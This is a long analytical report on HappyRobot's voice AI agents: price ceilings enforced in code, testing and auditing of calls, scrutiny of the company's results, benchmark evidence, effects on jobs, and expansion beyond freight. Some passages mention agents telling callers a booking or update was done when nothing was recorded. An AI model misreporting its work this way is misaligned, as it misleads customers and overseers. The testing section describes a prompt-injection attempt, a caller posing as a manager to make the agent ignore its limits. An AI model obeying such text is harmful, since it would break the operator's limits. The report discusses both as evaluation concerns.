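In freight, HappyRobot's agents negotiate with carriers for brokers. The company's case study of Circle Logistics, *200,000 Calls. Zero Extra Headcount*, says that Circle's agents present the load, negotiate the rate, confirm the booking and run fraud checks. They exchange data with the transport management system, the broker's authoritative database of loads. Circle and HappyRobot started with the most common conversations and left the unusual ones for later.

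Brokers commonly give a negotiator two figures for each load. Parade, which makes software for freight brokers, calls them "start buy", the price the broker hopes to pay, and "max buy", the most it will pay. The figures below are invented. The shipper is paying $1,000 to move the Dallas load. The broker posts it at $850 and sets a ceiling of $920, which would leave the broker at least $80. The code allows three rounds of bargaining and accepts a slightly higher price in each.

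| Round | Carrier asks for | Most the code will accept | Code's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $880 | Offer $870 |
| 2 | $940 | $900 | Offer $890 |
| 3 | $910 | $920 | Accept |

The broker pays $910 and keeps $90. After each demand, the model sends the carrier's figure to the code and gets back an instruction to accept, reject or offer a particular amount. It then has to phrase the answer to keep the driver on the line, perhaps by mentioning that the warehouse loads quickly. This design follows *Conversational AI for Freight Sales Intelligence*, a demonstration that an individual developer built on HappyRobot's platform. The agent in that demonstration must submit every offer to a separate program before agreeing to it. The model never needs to receive the $920 ceiling, so a driver can't talk it into revealing that number.

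A broker could instead write "never pay more than $920" in the prompt, the written instructions the model receives. A good model would follow this instruction nearly every time, but after a long argument about fuel costs it might agree to $950, or confuse the rate with another number from the call. If the booking tool accepted any figure the model sent, the broker would have a truck at $950 and $50 left instead of at least $80. With the ceiling in code, the program compares 950 with 920 and refuses the booking. The same check would refuse the million-dollar price that Acharya described to Lazarus.

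The check stops the booking, but the model could still tell the driver "$950 works for us" before the code rejects the figure. Because $950 is a plausible price, the driver may well take it as a real offer and insist on it. To prevent this, the builder would have to check the model's reply before the synthesiser speaks it, or take the price in the reply straight from the code.

A ceiling also doesn't prevent bad bargaining. An agent that paid $920 for every load would never break the rule, but if 800 of a month's 1,000 drivers would have taken $870, the broker would have overpaid them by a total of $40,000. To find this kind of mistake, a broker has to compare its agents' prices with what its own staff paid on similar loads.

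### Testing before launch

HappyRobot grades agents against rules it calls "northstars." HappyRobot's *Northstars* gives "never quote above the rate ceiling" as an example. Each rule has to be specific enough to check, like "always confirm the waybill number before disclosing shipment status" rather than "handle shipment queries well." Software drafts the rules from the agent's instructions, and people revise them. Northstars let testers and reviewers find out whether an agent broke a rule, but unlike a ceiling in code, they can't stop the agent from breaking it.

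To test the rate rule, HappyRobot has a simulated carrier keep pushing for more money and checks whether the agent still follows the rule. Other simulated callers are openly hostile. According to HappyRobot's *Governance*, they try to pull the agent off topic, extract private data or slip it new instructions (known as prompt injection). For instance, a caller might claim to be the broker's manager and tell the agent to ignore its limits.

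Customers can also write tests. Each test specifies a situation, the reply the agent should give and the tools it should use. The software grades the reply and the tool use separately, which matters because an agent can say "you're booked" without booking anything.

When an agent fails on a live call, the team can fix the problem and save the conversation as a regression test that every later version has to pass. The problem can still recur, because a language model may handle the same situation differently the next time and a real caller will phrase things differently. HappyRobot's *Audits and Tests* therefore goes too far when it claims that the issue "cannot reappear".

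Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* deals with this by running every scenario three times and reporting both how often at least one run succeeds and how often all three do. An agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each run would pass at least one of three 99.9% of the time, but all three only 73% of the time. The 73% figure is more useful to a freight broker making thousands of calls a day.

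### Reviewing live calls

Once an agent is working, an automated auditor reviews its calls. HappyRobot built the auditor from language models, older statistical methods and fixed rules. It measures how often the agent talks over callers, how long it takes to reply and how often callers ask for a person, and it checks whether the agent picked the right tool. It also uses the recording, since a transcript wouldn't show that the agent sounded clipped or left a five-second silence.

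When the auditor reviews a call, it records whether the agent passed each northstar, explains the result and suggests a correction for any failure. Staff can then mark each finding as resolved or dismiss it. They can also flag moments in a transcript themselves.

HappyRobot's descriptions of how many calls it reviews don't agree. *Robust observability in the same place you build* says the auditor reviews every call. Elsewhere, the company says customers can set the rate anywhere from 1% to 100%, and that 1% to 10% is enough to reveal systemic problems when there are many calls. Its governance page may explain part of the difference, because it describes audio checks on every voice session but behavioural checks on a sample.

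Reviewing a small random sample of calls can reveal a recurring mistake, but it misses most instances of it. Suppose a business handles 10,000 calls a day and its agent quotes a wrong fee on ten of them. An auditor that reviews a random 5% of calls has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of those mistakes on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. By then, the agent would have misinformed 70 people, and the auditor would have found three or four of them. A business can partly address this by reviewing a higher share of the riskiest calls, such as those where money changes hands.

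The auditor, an AI judge, can also be wrong. In one of HappyRobot's examples, a heating company's agent must never quote a repair price, but it says that a repair is "normally under two hundred, depending on parts". The judge passes this, presumably because the agent gave no exact figure. A person corrects the judge, and the sentence becomes an example of what to fail in future. *What to Measure When You Evaluate AI Agents* (Ybáñez, 2026) calls a badly calibrated judge the most common failure in evaluation, and recommends rechecking the judge's scores against people's whenever its underlying model changes.

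HappyRobot says it measures how well the auditor agrees with human reviewers, but gives no results. Simple agreement would be a poor measure. If 20 calls in 1,000 were bad, an auditor that passed every call would agree with the humans 98% of the time but catch none of the bad ones. HappyRobot recognises that an auditor needs both high recall (the share of bad calls it catches) and high precision (the share of its warnings that are right). If the auditor flagged 30 calls, including 15 of the 20 bad ones, its recall would be 75% and its precision 50%. A customer considering the auditor should ask for the recall and precision measured on that customer's own calls.

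Even so, many teams apparently don't routinely audit live work. Ybáñez cites a survey of 1,340 teams by LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. Only 37.3% of the teams ran evaluations on live traffic.

### Passing a call to a person

An agent can transfer a call to a person when the caller asks for one, when a tool keeps failing, or when the caller has a problem that the business wants its staff to handle, such as a billing dispute. HappyRobot says that person receives the full conversation history, so the caller shouldn't have to start again.

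Some transfers are planned. In comments published by the speech-recognition company Deepgram, Palafox described agents collecting rates from carriers and passing one of the best to a human sales representative. The agent handles the many calls that don't lead to a booking, and the representative talks to the driver who might take the load.

HappyRobot also tracks the autonomous resolution rate, the share of enquiries an agent settles without passing them to a person. Customers like a high rate because it saves staff time. But a business could also raise the rate by making its staff harder to reach, and a caller who gave up in frustration might look like one who didn't need help. The auditor also counts requests for a person and estimates callers' mood, which can help customers spot this problem if they check those figures alongside the resolution rate.

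### Mistakes the checks can miss

An agent can reach a correct answer through a faulty process. Ybáñez gives the example of a bank customer who asks for their checking account balance. The agent reads the savings account instead, but the two balances happen to match that day. The agent would pass a test that checked only the answer. Catching the error requires checking which record the agent opened, which HappyRobot's tests can do because they grade tool use separately.

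In another of Ybáñez's examples, an agent handles a refund correctly up to the last step but never writes it to the payment system. Each action looks right, but the customer never gets the money. The workflow can catch this by reading the record afterwards to confirm that it has changed, a check that is easy to add in code.

A wrong entry in the customer's database is much harder to find. Suppose a debtor paid, but a clerk credited the payment to someone else's account. The workflow fetches an unpaid invoice, the agent asks for the money, and the proposed plan satisfies the policy. The auditor compares the agent's words with the record and finds that they match. Every step has worked as designed, but the business is asking for money it isn't owed. Similarly, if someone at the broker typed a ceiling of $9,200 instead of $920, the code would enforce $9,200.

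The debtor is the person most likely to notice the wrong invoice. If the debtor says "I paid that on Monday," a well-designed agent would stop and have somebody check the bank statement rather than treat the claim as an objection to overcome. Tewari's workflow has a category for billing errors, but it assigns categories before the call, based on earlier emails. The agent would need a way to change the category during the conversation.

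Mistakes in the instructions can go undetected for a similar reason. HappyRobot drafts many of its northstars from the agent's prompt, so if the prompt gives the wrong warranty period, the northstar may repeat it, and an agent that misinforms every caller will pass. Human reviewers could spot the error only if they compare the northstar with the actual warranty.

The auditor also can't tell whether a caller is telling the truth. A driver can promise to arrive at eight while the truck is still 200 miles away. The agent would accurately record the promised time, and the auditor would have no reason to fail the call. The broker would find out from a tracking device or a call from the warehouse.

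## Results in use and the effect on staff

HappyRobot published five results when it announced the Series C. According to Dean, one customer is automating 28,000 hours of work a month. In customer care, the agents score 9.4 out of 10 for satisfaction and settle more than 70% of enquiries on their own. Customers' operational teams have ten times their previous capacity, and their sales teams have earned five times as much through channels they previously underused. Dean gives no baseline, sample size or method for any of these results. HappyRobot's case studies and product pages supply some of this information, which makes several of the results look narrower.

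### The five headline figures

The 28,000 hours a month come from one customer, which Dean doesn't name. They could be hours that agents spent working, which HappyRobot can get from its logs, or hours that people would have needed for the same work, which somebody has to estimate. For comparison, HappyRobot reports that its agents have handled 200,000 calls from carriers for the trucking company U.S. Xpress, lasting 400,000 minutes. That is an average of two minutes a call and a total of about 6,700 hours, less than a quarter of what the unnamed customer automates every month.

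If each call took two minutes, 28,000 hours would be 840,000 calls a month. That is possible, since HappyRobot's *Putting agents to work* gives a total of more than 15 million interactions a month across all customers. But emails and data entry may well account for some of the hours. The 28,000-hour figure is decent evidence that at least one customer uses the agents heavily, but it doesn't show how well they did the work.

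The satisfaction score also seems to come from one customer. HappyRobot's *AI customer support agents* reports a 9.4 at the Spanish energy company Naturgy in the "first weeks of operation". An agent there answers the technical-service line, runs a diagnostic on each call and arranges a technician if the problem needs one. HappyRobot probably turned this good early result into a general claim, though other customers might have scored 9.4 too.

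HappyRobot doesn't say how many callers answered the survey, or what Naturgy's own staff used to score. The average also depends on which callers were surveyed. For example, if 700 of 1,000 callers would give 9.4 and the other 300, who hang up in frustration, would give 4, a survey that reaches only people who stay to the end would average 9.4 instead of the 7.8 for all callers.

The 70% resolution rate depends on what counts as resolved. For example, HappyRobot reports that its agent at Encompass, which supplies replacement parts for household appliances, transfers about 36% of calls, and concludes that the other 64% of callers got what they needed. Encompass counted only handoffs to staff as failures, so the 64% would include anyone who hung up without getting help.

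Encompass's callers have to read out long model numbers, and one wrong character brings up the wrong part. Early versions of the agent confused "B" with "8" and "D" with "T". HappyRobot's engineer and Encompass's staff worked through these errors by changing how the system transcribed the numbers and adding checks on them. Getting 64% of such calls through without a transfer is a respectable result, even if some of those callers left without an answer. (HappyRobot also reports "93% non negative customer sentiment" at Encompass, which would include callers who felt nothing much either way.)

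At U.S. Xpress, the agent handles 70% to 75% of incoming carrier calls without human involvement. Most of this work may be screening, since the company estimates that 60% to 70% of its calls came from carriers that were unqualified or couldn't move the load they were asking about. If the agent turns away 65 such callers in every 100, it needs to complete only 7 of the other 35 calls to reach 72%.

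Screening callers is still useful. A previous supplier's phone-number check caught only about 5% of callers, the most obvious frauds, and staff had to talk to the rest. The first version of HappyRobot's agent freed about 80 hours of talk time a week, equal to two full-time jobs. But turning away a driver with the wrong trailer is much easier than working out why someone's boiler has stopped. Dean's 70% average covers customer care, so it probably leaves out U.S. Xpress, but customer care also mixes easy and difficult calls. Without separate figures for each, a buyer can't tell which calls the agents settle.

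The closest match for the tenfold increase in capacity is a case study of WWEX Group, one of the largest US freight brokers. In HappyRobot's *Voice AI to Operating System*, Brian Andalman, a vice president at WWEX, says that six agents completed 50,000 load-tracking tasks in their first full month, when one person would have done 5,000. The agents therefore did the work of ten people, but HappyRobot's summary at the top of the page compares them with "human team capacity". If WWEX had 20 people on the job, they could have done 100,000 tasks, and the agents would have increased the team's capacity by 50%.

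Dividing by one person also makes the multiple depend on how busy the month was. With twice as many loads to track, the same agents would have achieved a twentyfold increase without getting any better. The tasks must also be short, because 5,000 a month is about one every two minutes of working time. HappyRobot gives WWEX's volume as 25,000 loads tracked a month, so if that figure applies to the same period, the agents did two tasks per load. According to the case study, every load has "dozens of touchpoints", so either one task covers many of these or the agents were handling a small part of the work.

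WWEX estimates that it saves a "6-figure" sum a year, or between $100,000 and $1 million. For ten people's work, that is $10,000 to $100,000 per person. The lower end would be believable for the offshore staff who used to track the loads.

The fivefold rise in sales revenue has the weakest support. Dean names neither the customers nor the channels, and an underused channel starts from a low base. If a sales team earned $10,000 a month from phoning lapsed customers and agents raised that to $50,000, the channel's revenue would rise fivefold, but total revenue at a company with monthly sales of $10 million would rise by only 0.4%.

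HappyRobot's website gives a sixth figure, a 75% reduction in costs, beside the claim that agents handle 70% of enquiries on their own. The two are hard to reconcile if they describe the same operation. If staff still take 30 of every 100 calls at the same cost as before, even an agent that cost nothing would save only 70%. To reach 75%, the calls that go to staff would have to become cheaper, perhaps because the agent has already taken the caller's details, or the agent would have to handle the more expensive calls.

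### An experiment with three voices

HappyRobot has published one controlled experiment in enough detail to examine. A large telecoms company used an agent to phone customers who regularly exceeded their plan's limits and offer them a better-suited plan. For three weeks, the system randomly assigned each call one of three synthetic voices: Voice A, which the company was already using, and two alternatives. Cordova reports the share of calls in which the customer accepted an upgrade and the share in which the customer engaged with the agent at all. The last column below is the first share divided by the second.

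| Voice | Accepted an upgrade | Engaged with the agent | Acceptances as a share of engaged customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (already in use) | 13.01% | 52.00% | 25.0% |
| B | 15.68% | 54.08% | 29.0% |
| C | 12.09% | 49.92% | 24.2% |

Voice B sold about 20% more upgrades than Voice A, and Voice C about 7% fewer. Cordova labels both differences statistically significant but doesn't give the number of calls. It is possible to work out roughly how many there must have been. At the usual 5% level, a difference has to be at least 1.96 times its standard error, which shrinks as the number of calls grows. For the smaller gap, between A and C, the minimum number of calls per voice is

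1.96² × (0.1301 × 0.8699 + 0.1209 × 0.8791) ÷ 0.0092² ≈ 9,960.

If HappyRobot split the calls equally, it needed about 10,000 per voice, or 30,000 in total. That is about 1,400 calls a day, which a large telecoms company could easily supply. A stricter test that corrected for two comparisons with Voice A would need about 13,000 per voice. The larger gap, between A and B, would have been significant with about 1,300 per voice. With 10,000 calls per voice, the 95% confidence interval for Voice B's advantage would run from about 1.7 to 3.6 percentage points.

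The main result is therefore believable, and nobody could have heard a difference that small by listening to a few calls.

Cordova argues, less convincingly, that Voice B gained most of its advantage early in the call, because it sounded natural enough to keep people on the line. If only engaged customers accepted upgrades, and the extra engaged customers accepted at Voice A's rate of 25%, better engagement would have raised the sales rate from 13.01% to only about 13.5%. Most of the rise to 15.68% would have come later, from persuading more of the people who were already listening. This better fits Cordova's other explanation, that Voice B read out prices and overage charges more clearly.

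Listening tests also suggest that a more human-sounding voice may not be a more successful one. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) describes two experiments. One group of listeners chose which of two agents sounded more like a real person, and another chose which they would prefer to talk to. As the title indicates, the answers diverged.

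It is also unclear what the experiment measured. Cordova first says the main measure is accepted upgrades, then says the outcome the customer cares about is "duty paid". Later, Cordova refers to "the same 22% baseline", although Voice A's rate was 13.01%. Collecting duty sounds more like customs work, which HappyRobot lists among the jobs at DHL, so the post may mix two experiments. The results table refers to upgrades throughout, so upgrades are the natural reading, but a company asking readers to trust its statistics should have caught these inconsistencies.

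All three voices belonged to AI agents, so the experiment can't show whether an agent sells better than a person. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) compares an AI agent with human callers, though by evaluators' scores rather than sales. Seven experienced evaluators scored anonymised recordings without knowing which callers were human. The AI matched people at introductions and explaining the product, but was worse at handling objections and closing the sale. After its developers revised the prompt and the model, it made up much of the difference.

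A proper comparison would measure sales on the same traffic. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) uses a design for text chat that HappyRobot could adapt. It compares an AI sales agent with 59 human staff at 20 businesses, including hotels and furniture shops, during the staff's working hours. The staff kept their usual tools and incentives, and the agent disclosed that it was an AI. The agent counted as no worse than the staff only if it was statistically unlikely to convert over 10% fewer customers. The design also includes the cost of monitoring the agent, which comparing only the price per call would miss.

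### What customers say

DHL is probably HappyRobot's best-known customer. DHL Supply Chain, the division that runs warehouses and transport for other companies, uses the agents to schedule appointments, phone drivers and coordinate urgent warehouse work. DHL (2025) says these deployments "target" hundreds of thousands of emails and millions of voice minutes a year, so it is unclear how much of that the agents already handled. If "millions" meant three million, that would be 50,000 hours a year, or about 4,200 a month, so even a large phone operation by DHL's standards could fall far short of 28,000 hours a month.

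DHL describes the impact as "measurable", with much less manual effort and faster responses, but publishes no measurements. Its account still carries weight because the division spent more than 18 months looking for and testing uses of AI before the announcement, and then chose to expand its work with HappyRobot. Companies sometimes expand disappointing projects, but DHL's experience with automation makes it less likely than most to do so because of an impressive demonstration. HappyRobot now counts more than ten uses in three DHL divisions.

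Smaller customers give similar reports. HappyRobot reports that in a pilot at MODE Global, a freight broker in Dallas, its agent immediately answered 100% of incoming carrier calls. That result is close to guaranteed for software that can take many calls at once. As for whether the calls led to bookings at better prices, HappyRobot says only that early negotiations "showed the foundations for improved margin performance". MODE nonetheless plans to extend the agents to all its offices.

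HappyRobot's case study of Circle Logistics reports that the automation rate "keeps climbing" but doesn't give the rate. It has the same headline as the U.S. Xpress case study, "200,000 Calls. Zero Extra Headcount", but only the U.S. Xpress page has figures to support it.

WWEX's first attempt to automate load tracking failed because the customer it started with had too many peculiarities. The team then divided a load's progress into six stages, gave each its own agent, and had the system running in six weeks. U.S. Xpress tried many uses at once before settling on a few. Both companies succeeded after narrowing the job, which fits the general pattern of success with frequent, predictable tasks. HappyRobot chooses which customers to write about, so its case studies can't show how often a narrower second attempt also fails.

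### Independent tests of voice agents

Outside researchers have tested other companies' voice agents on tasks like these, with results well below HappyRobot's. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. In one, a simulated caller wanted to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. Software checked whether the agent left the company's database in the right state after each call. The models completed 31% to 51% of the tasks on a clean line with American accents, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in writing.

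Ray and colleagues also added the difficulties separately in the retail tasks. Accents lowered completion by 10 percentage points on average, interruptions and similar disturbances by 7, and noise by 4. The effects differed widely between models, with accents lowering completion by 18 points for xAI's model and only 1 for Google's. The accents came from speech software, so the exact numbers may not hold for real callers. Still, a broker whose drivers have many different accents should test an agent on recordings of its own calls rather than rely on a general score.

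The worst bottleneck was checking the caller's identity. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and then couldn't open the account. Encompass had the same kind of error with model numbers. One agent also told a caller, "I've updated your shipping address", but hadn't changed anything.

These scores quickly went out of date. *𝜏-voice*, an update from Sierra, where most of the researchers work, puts the best voice model at 67% in April 2026, up from 30% in August 2025. Most of the gain came from a new xAI model that reasons before it acts. Sierra sells customer-service agents, but it has released the tasks and software so that others can repeat the test.

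*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, September 2026) reports a harder test, in which 14 voice systems handled 100 calls to an electricity company's billing line, with each call repeated three times. A caller might ask whether paperless billing was on, have it switched on, and then arrange to pay a debt in instalments. The best system completed 44.7% of the calls and the worst 17.3%. The researchers work for Veris AI, which develops software for simulating such calls, and they deliberately chose difficult combinations of requests. In preparatory runs, one agent succeeded on 84% of calls with a single request but only 25% of calls with four.

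In a typical HappyRobot freight call, a driver confirms an arrival time, which is much more like a single request than a long process. That makes the company's reported rates in freight easier to believe, but it also makes them weaker evidence that the product can handle the long processes its investors talk about.

Background speech caused far more trouble than other noise. Meyer and colleagues found that street noise made little difference, with 41.4% of calls completed, compared with 38.7% on a clean line. Completion fell to 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with a television on. Agents mistook the broadcast for the caller, answered it, or stopped partway through their replies. A radio in a truck cab could have the same effect, though suppliers can reduce the problem. At least two of the systems ran without noise reduction, and HappyRobot says it filters out noise.

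Meyer and colleagues' most relevant finding for HappyRobot's figures is that the agent had failed on 1,122 (54.2%) of the 2,072 calls that the simulated caller treated as successful. For instance, the agent might have told the caller that a payment was recorded when it had recorded the wrong amount or nothing. A call like that would count as resolved without a transfer, and a real caller might give it a 10. The calls were chosen for their difficulty, so the 54.2% rate should not be applied to HappyRobot. But the finding shows that neither caller satisfaction nor a low transfer rate can prove that an agent did the work.

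Researchers at the software company ServiceNow reported a related problem in a post on Hugging Face. Across 20 systems, those that completed more tasks tended to give callers a worse experience. A customer could guard against this by checking a sample of its records after calls and counting how many people call back about the same thing within a week.

The systems are also inconsistent. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), an earlier test by the same group on 100 banking calls, one system's completion rate varied by 17 percentage points between runs of the same calls. On 45 of the 100 tasks in the electricity test, the median system passed on some attempts and failed on others, partly because the background noise changed between attempts. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) therefore uses a stricter measure. An agent passes only if it records a detail, such as a name, exactly right in all three conditions, which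 are a normal line, a noisy line and a caller who keeps interrupting.

Agents also tend to do worse when the caller has to do part of the job. *DuplexWorld* (2026) cites a test in which text-based agents' success rate fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when they had to guide a user instead of acting alone. Naturgy's technical-service agent has to guide the caller, because only the caller can look at the boiler.

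Neither Ray and colleagues nor Meyer and colleagues tested HappyRobot, but there are reasons to expect it to do better than the systems they tested. Six of the 14 systems in the electricity test used the same language model, yet their completion rates ranged from 17.3% to 36.4%. The software around the model therefore affects results, and that software is most of what HappyRobot sells. HappyRobot can also adapt an agent to one customer for weeks and pass difficult calls to staff, while the electricity test consisted entirely of calls that agents were meant to finish themselves. But real callers are less patient than Ray and colleagues' simulated ones. HappyRobot could reduce this uncertainty by entering the tests, since Sierra invites suppliers to submit their systems.

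### What happens to the staff

At 160 hours a month each, 28,000 hours is the work of 175 full-time employees. The real number could be higher, because nobody spends every paid hour on calls and emails. If staff spent 70% of their time on them, the same work would take 250 people. The number could also be lower if some of the calls are ones that nobody used to make, such as reminders to customers the company had ignored. If those took up half the hours, the agents would have taken over the work of about 88 people.

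Either way, that doesn't mean anyone was dismissed. HappyRobot and its customers consistently say that staff move to better work. HappyRobot writes that the change at Circle "hasn't eliminated jobs; it's redefined them". It also says that WWEX's offshore tracking team now handles exceptions in other departments. Lindsay Bridges, head of human resources at DHL Supply Chain, told DHL's press office that the agents relieve staff of repetitive tasks and make jobs more attractive while qualified people are scarce.

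This account is plausible, particularly where people leave often and are hard to replace. But WWEX, Circle and DHL give no staff numbers from before and after, and "zero extra headcount" is itself an effect on employment. If a growing broker would have hired 20 people and now hires none, there are 20 fewer jobs than there would have been. An employer can also cut existing jobs without dismissing anyone. In a department of 1,000 where 30% of staff leave each year, it could cut 175 posts in seven months by not replacing leavers.

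HappyRobot can take a large share of the $26 billion outsourcing market that its investor Andreessen Horowitz identified only if its customers spend less of that money on people. Many of those people work for contractors, so a broker could truthfully report that all its own employees had moved to more interesting work even though a call centre in Colombia or Mexico had lost its contract. WWEX is a counterexample if its offshore team kept its jobs, but HappyRobot doesn't say how many people were in the team or how many remain.

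HappyRobot's advertising is also less reassuring about jobs than its case studies. The company tells potential customers that their teams will focus on exceptions and relationships, but it also advertises on the same page round-the-clock service with "No night-shift staffing" and the 75% cut in costs. Wages are most of the cost of an operation staffed mainly by people on phones, so it is hard to see how a customer could save 75% without paying for far fewer hours of work.

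HappyRobot's customers don't have to use the agents to cut costs. Terrell Sheridan, who leads Naturgy's work on generative AI, says on HappyRobot's page that Naturgy is building its agent to improve quality, not to save money. If Naturgy keeps its staff and uses the agent for calls that used to wait in a queue or go unanswered overnight, callers benefit and nobody loses work. An employer under pressure to cut costs could use the same software to replace staff, and demand for freight could influence that choice as much as the quality of the agents. WWEX began its project during a sharp downturn in freight rates and, by HappyRobot's account, chose to prepare for the recovery instead of simply cutting costs.

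Research on AI and employment applies only partly to HappyRobot. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) discusses three field experiments on fairly simple tasks. All three found productivity gains, but they differed on which workers benefited. In the customer-support experiment, an AI system suggested replies while a person handled the conversation, and novices became faster and better by relying on the suggestions. HappyRobot's agents handle the conversation themselves, so a new carrier sales representative might get no help from them and lose the easy calls on which beginners usually learn the job.

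Alibaba has tried an arrangement closer to HappyRobot's. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an August 2024 experiment with 647 Alibaba customer-service workers and about 680,000 online chats. Workers in the treatment group supervised an AI system on the chats it could handle and dealt with the others themselves. Alibaba paid them for the supervised chats by volume, whether or not the AI did the work. It gave the system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

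Pay could be affected in freight as well. If an AI agent takes the simple calls, a representative may handle fewer calls a day, and each is likely to be longer and harder. Representatives who earn a bonus for each load booked could lose income unless the employer changes the bonus, even if the employer now describes their job as more strategic.

A customer could use its existing records to test the claim that staff move to better work. It would need to compare its number of employees, contractor hours and freight volume before it started using the agents with the same figures a year later. It would also need to check how many of the people who used to make the calls still work there and what they earn.

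## Moving from freight into energy, telecoms, insurance and banking

HappyRobot now has to show that agents built for freight also work in other industries, a test The Next Web said the Series C will pay for. There is little evidence so far. The company has a live agent at one named energy company and has run another at an unnamed telecoms company, but it hasn't published an example from an insurer or a bank.

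### What carries over from freight

An energy company's AI agent has to do many of the same things as a freight broker's. It answers the phone, works out when the caller has finished speaking, looks something up and records the result. HappyRobot can reuse its phone gateway, workflow engine and auditor, as well as its turn-taking models, since customers pause in the middle of reading out an account number just as drivers do.

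HappyRobot's agents need a different vocabulary outside freight. In Spain, every gas or electricity connection has an identifying code of at least 20 characters, the CUPS. If a transcriber gets each character right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it would get a 20-character code wrong about 18% of the time, compared with 6% for a six-digit motor carrier number used in freight. An energy company would do better to find the account from the caller's phone number or identity card and use the CUPS only as a check.

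Connections to customers' software carry over less well. In May 2026, HappyRobot's *The Enterprise Platform to Build, Deploy, and Manage an AI Workforce* named eight transport management systems with ready-made connections. It mentioned "core banking systems" only as a category and named no utility billing system or insurance claims system. HappyRobot's engineers can write the missing connections or use a browser agent, which works through a web page as an employee would. A browser agent is a quick way to connect to an old system, but it could stop working if the page changes.

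Each industry also has its own rules and exceptions. The code that caps a carrier's pay at $920 could also cap a gas customer's instalments at three, but someone at the gas company has to supply that limit. Other cases have no equivalent in freight. If a caller asking about a bill mentions a smell of gas, the agent has to stop discussing the bill and send the caller to the emergency line.

The parts that carry over most easily from freight are mostly the ones HappyRobot calls increasingly interchangeable in its own essay. HappyRobot starts well ahead of a company that has never built a phone agent, but perhaps not far ahead of one that has built them for call centres.

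### The evidence by industry

HappyRobot's website has eight customer stories. Six are about freight and logistics companies, one is about the appliance-parts supplier Encompass, and one is about Naturgy. Companies usually publish case studies some time after a sale, so HappyRobot may have newer customers in other industries that aren't ready to speak publicly. The table shows what is public about the main examples.

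| Industry | Company | What the agents do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Naturgy | Answer the technical-service line, run a diagnostic and arrange technicians | Live |
| Energy | Repsol | Not published | Named as a customer |
| Telecoms | Unnamed | Phone customers to offer a better plan | Live for at least three weeks |
| Insurance | Tokio Marine | Not published | Investment and partnership |
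| Banking | Bankinter | Not published | Investment |
| Staffing | Job&Talent | Interview job candidates | Live, but HappyRobot's role is unclear |

Naturgy is the strongest example because the agent there deals with the public and does more than answer questions. HappyRobot's page about the partnership doesn't mention the agent's tasks, results or launch date. It is mainly praise from Sheridan, who values HappyRobot's willingness to "embed with our teams and build with us". The known details of the agent's work come from a separate product page.

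In September, Economía Digital's *Una IA española se impone a los operadores humanos* (2026) reported that HappyRobot's system had earned better ratings than human operators working for companies in the IBEX 35, the index of Spain's largest listed companies. The ratings would be good evidence that the agents work outside freight if people and agents took the same kinds of calls. If the agents took the simple calls and passed angry callers to staff, the staff would score lower however well they did their jobs.

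Naturgy uses several suppliers for customer service, so winning one phone line there doesn't mean HappyRobot will win the rest. According to IBM's *Nedgia Transforms its Customer Service with a Pioneering Virtual AI Agent Solution* (2025), IBM built the AI agents for Naturgy's gas distribution company, Nedgia. A notice on the EU's procurement site, TED's *WS2999319676_[2026-0168] PS_2026 APSER DATA MEJORA CONTINUA AMAZON CONNECT* (2026), shows that Naturgy also awarded a contract in 2026 for continued improvement of its system on Amazon Connect, Amazon's call-centre software.

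HappyRobot names Repsol as a customer but has published no account of the work. Repsol (2025) announced a pilot of its own platform, on which employees build groups of coordinating AI agents, so Repsol's progress with AI agents in general is not evidence of progress by HappyRobot.

The telecoms example is the voice experiment, in which an agent sold plan upgrades to existing customers. It shows that HappyRobot can run a large calling campaign outside freight. But selling an upgrade from a short script is a narrow task, so a good result is little evidence that the agents could fix a broken broadband connection.

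In insurance, HappyRobot has only a partnership with Tokio Marine. Becker writes in *Announcing our partnership with Tokio Marine* that the insurer's venture fund will help HappyRobot expand in Japan and the rest of Asia. The fund's managing partner, Yuto Nash Nakanishi, talks about reducing risk in the global supply chain but doesn't mention claims or policies. FinTech Global's *Tokio Marine partners with OpenAI to boost AI adoption* (2025) reports that the insurer planned to use OpenAI's technology for contract management, enquiries and documents, which are much closer to the work HappyRobot would want from an insurer.

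The evidence for HappyRobot's results in banking consists of claims that name no bank. Philbert of Eurazeo said in Dean's announcement that customers in banking, among other industries, were getting exceptional returns. HappyRobot advertises a 119-fold return on collections, which it calculates by dividing the cash collected by the cost of collecting it, but it doesn't attribute the result to a bank. The calculation also overstates the agent's effect because it includes payments that would have arrived without the calls. If calls costing €1,000 were followed by €119,000 in payments, but €114,000 would have arrived anyway, the calls brought in €5,000, or five times their cost.

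Staffing has the largest published figures, but HappyRobot's contribution is least clear there. The Spanish company Job&Talent, which supplies warehouse and factory workers, uses an AI recruiter called Clara to interview candidates by phone. Job&Talent (2025) reported more than 190,000 interviews and 22,000 hires since late 2024, but credited its own "proprietary AI agent layer" and didn't name HappyRobot. HappyRobot's *Job&Talent* describes Clara at length without saying which parts HappyRobot supplies.

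HappyRobot also describes an unnamed "national staffing firm" whose AI recruiter has held over a million interviews and produced more than 20,000 hires. That is roughly one hire per 50 interviews, compared with one per nine for Clara, so the two are probably different companies or count interviews differently. Staffing is also fairly close to logistics, since many of the workers go to warehouses.

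### The engineers who install the agents

HappyRobot relies on forward deployed engineers to adapt its agents to new customers. According to Georgia Southern University's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026), such engineers also report back to their employer, so a workaround built for three customers can become a product feature.

HappyRobot's early deployments used engineers to deliver one well-defined job. HappyRobot's account of the role says they kept finding other work to automate once they spent time with the customer's staff, so the company gave them responsibility from the first investigation through to live use. (The author, Carlos Becker, worked on machine learning for energy companies before joining.)

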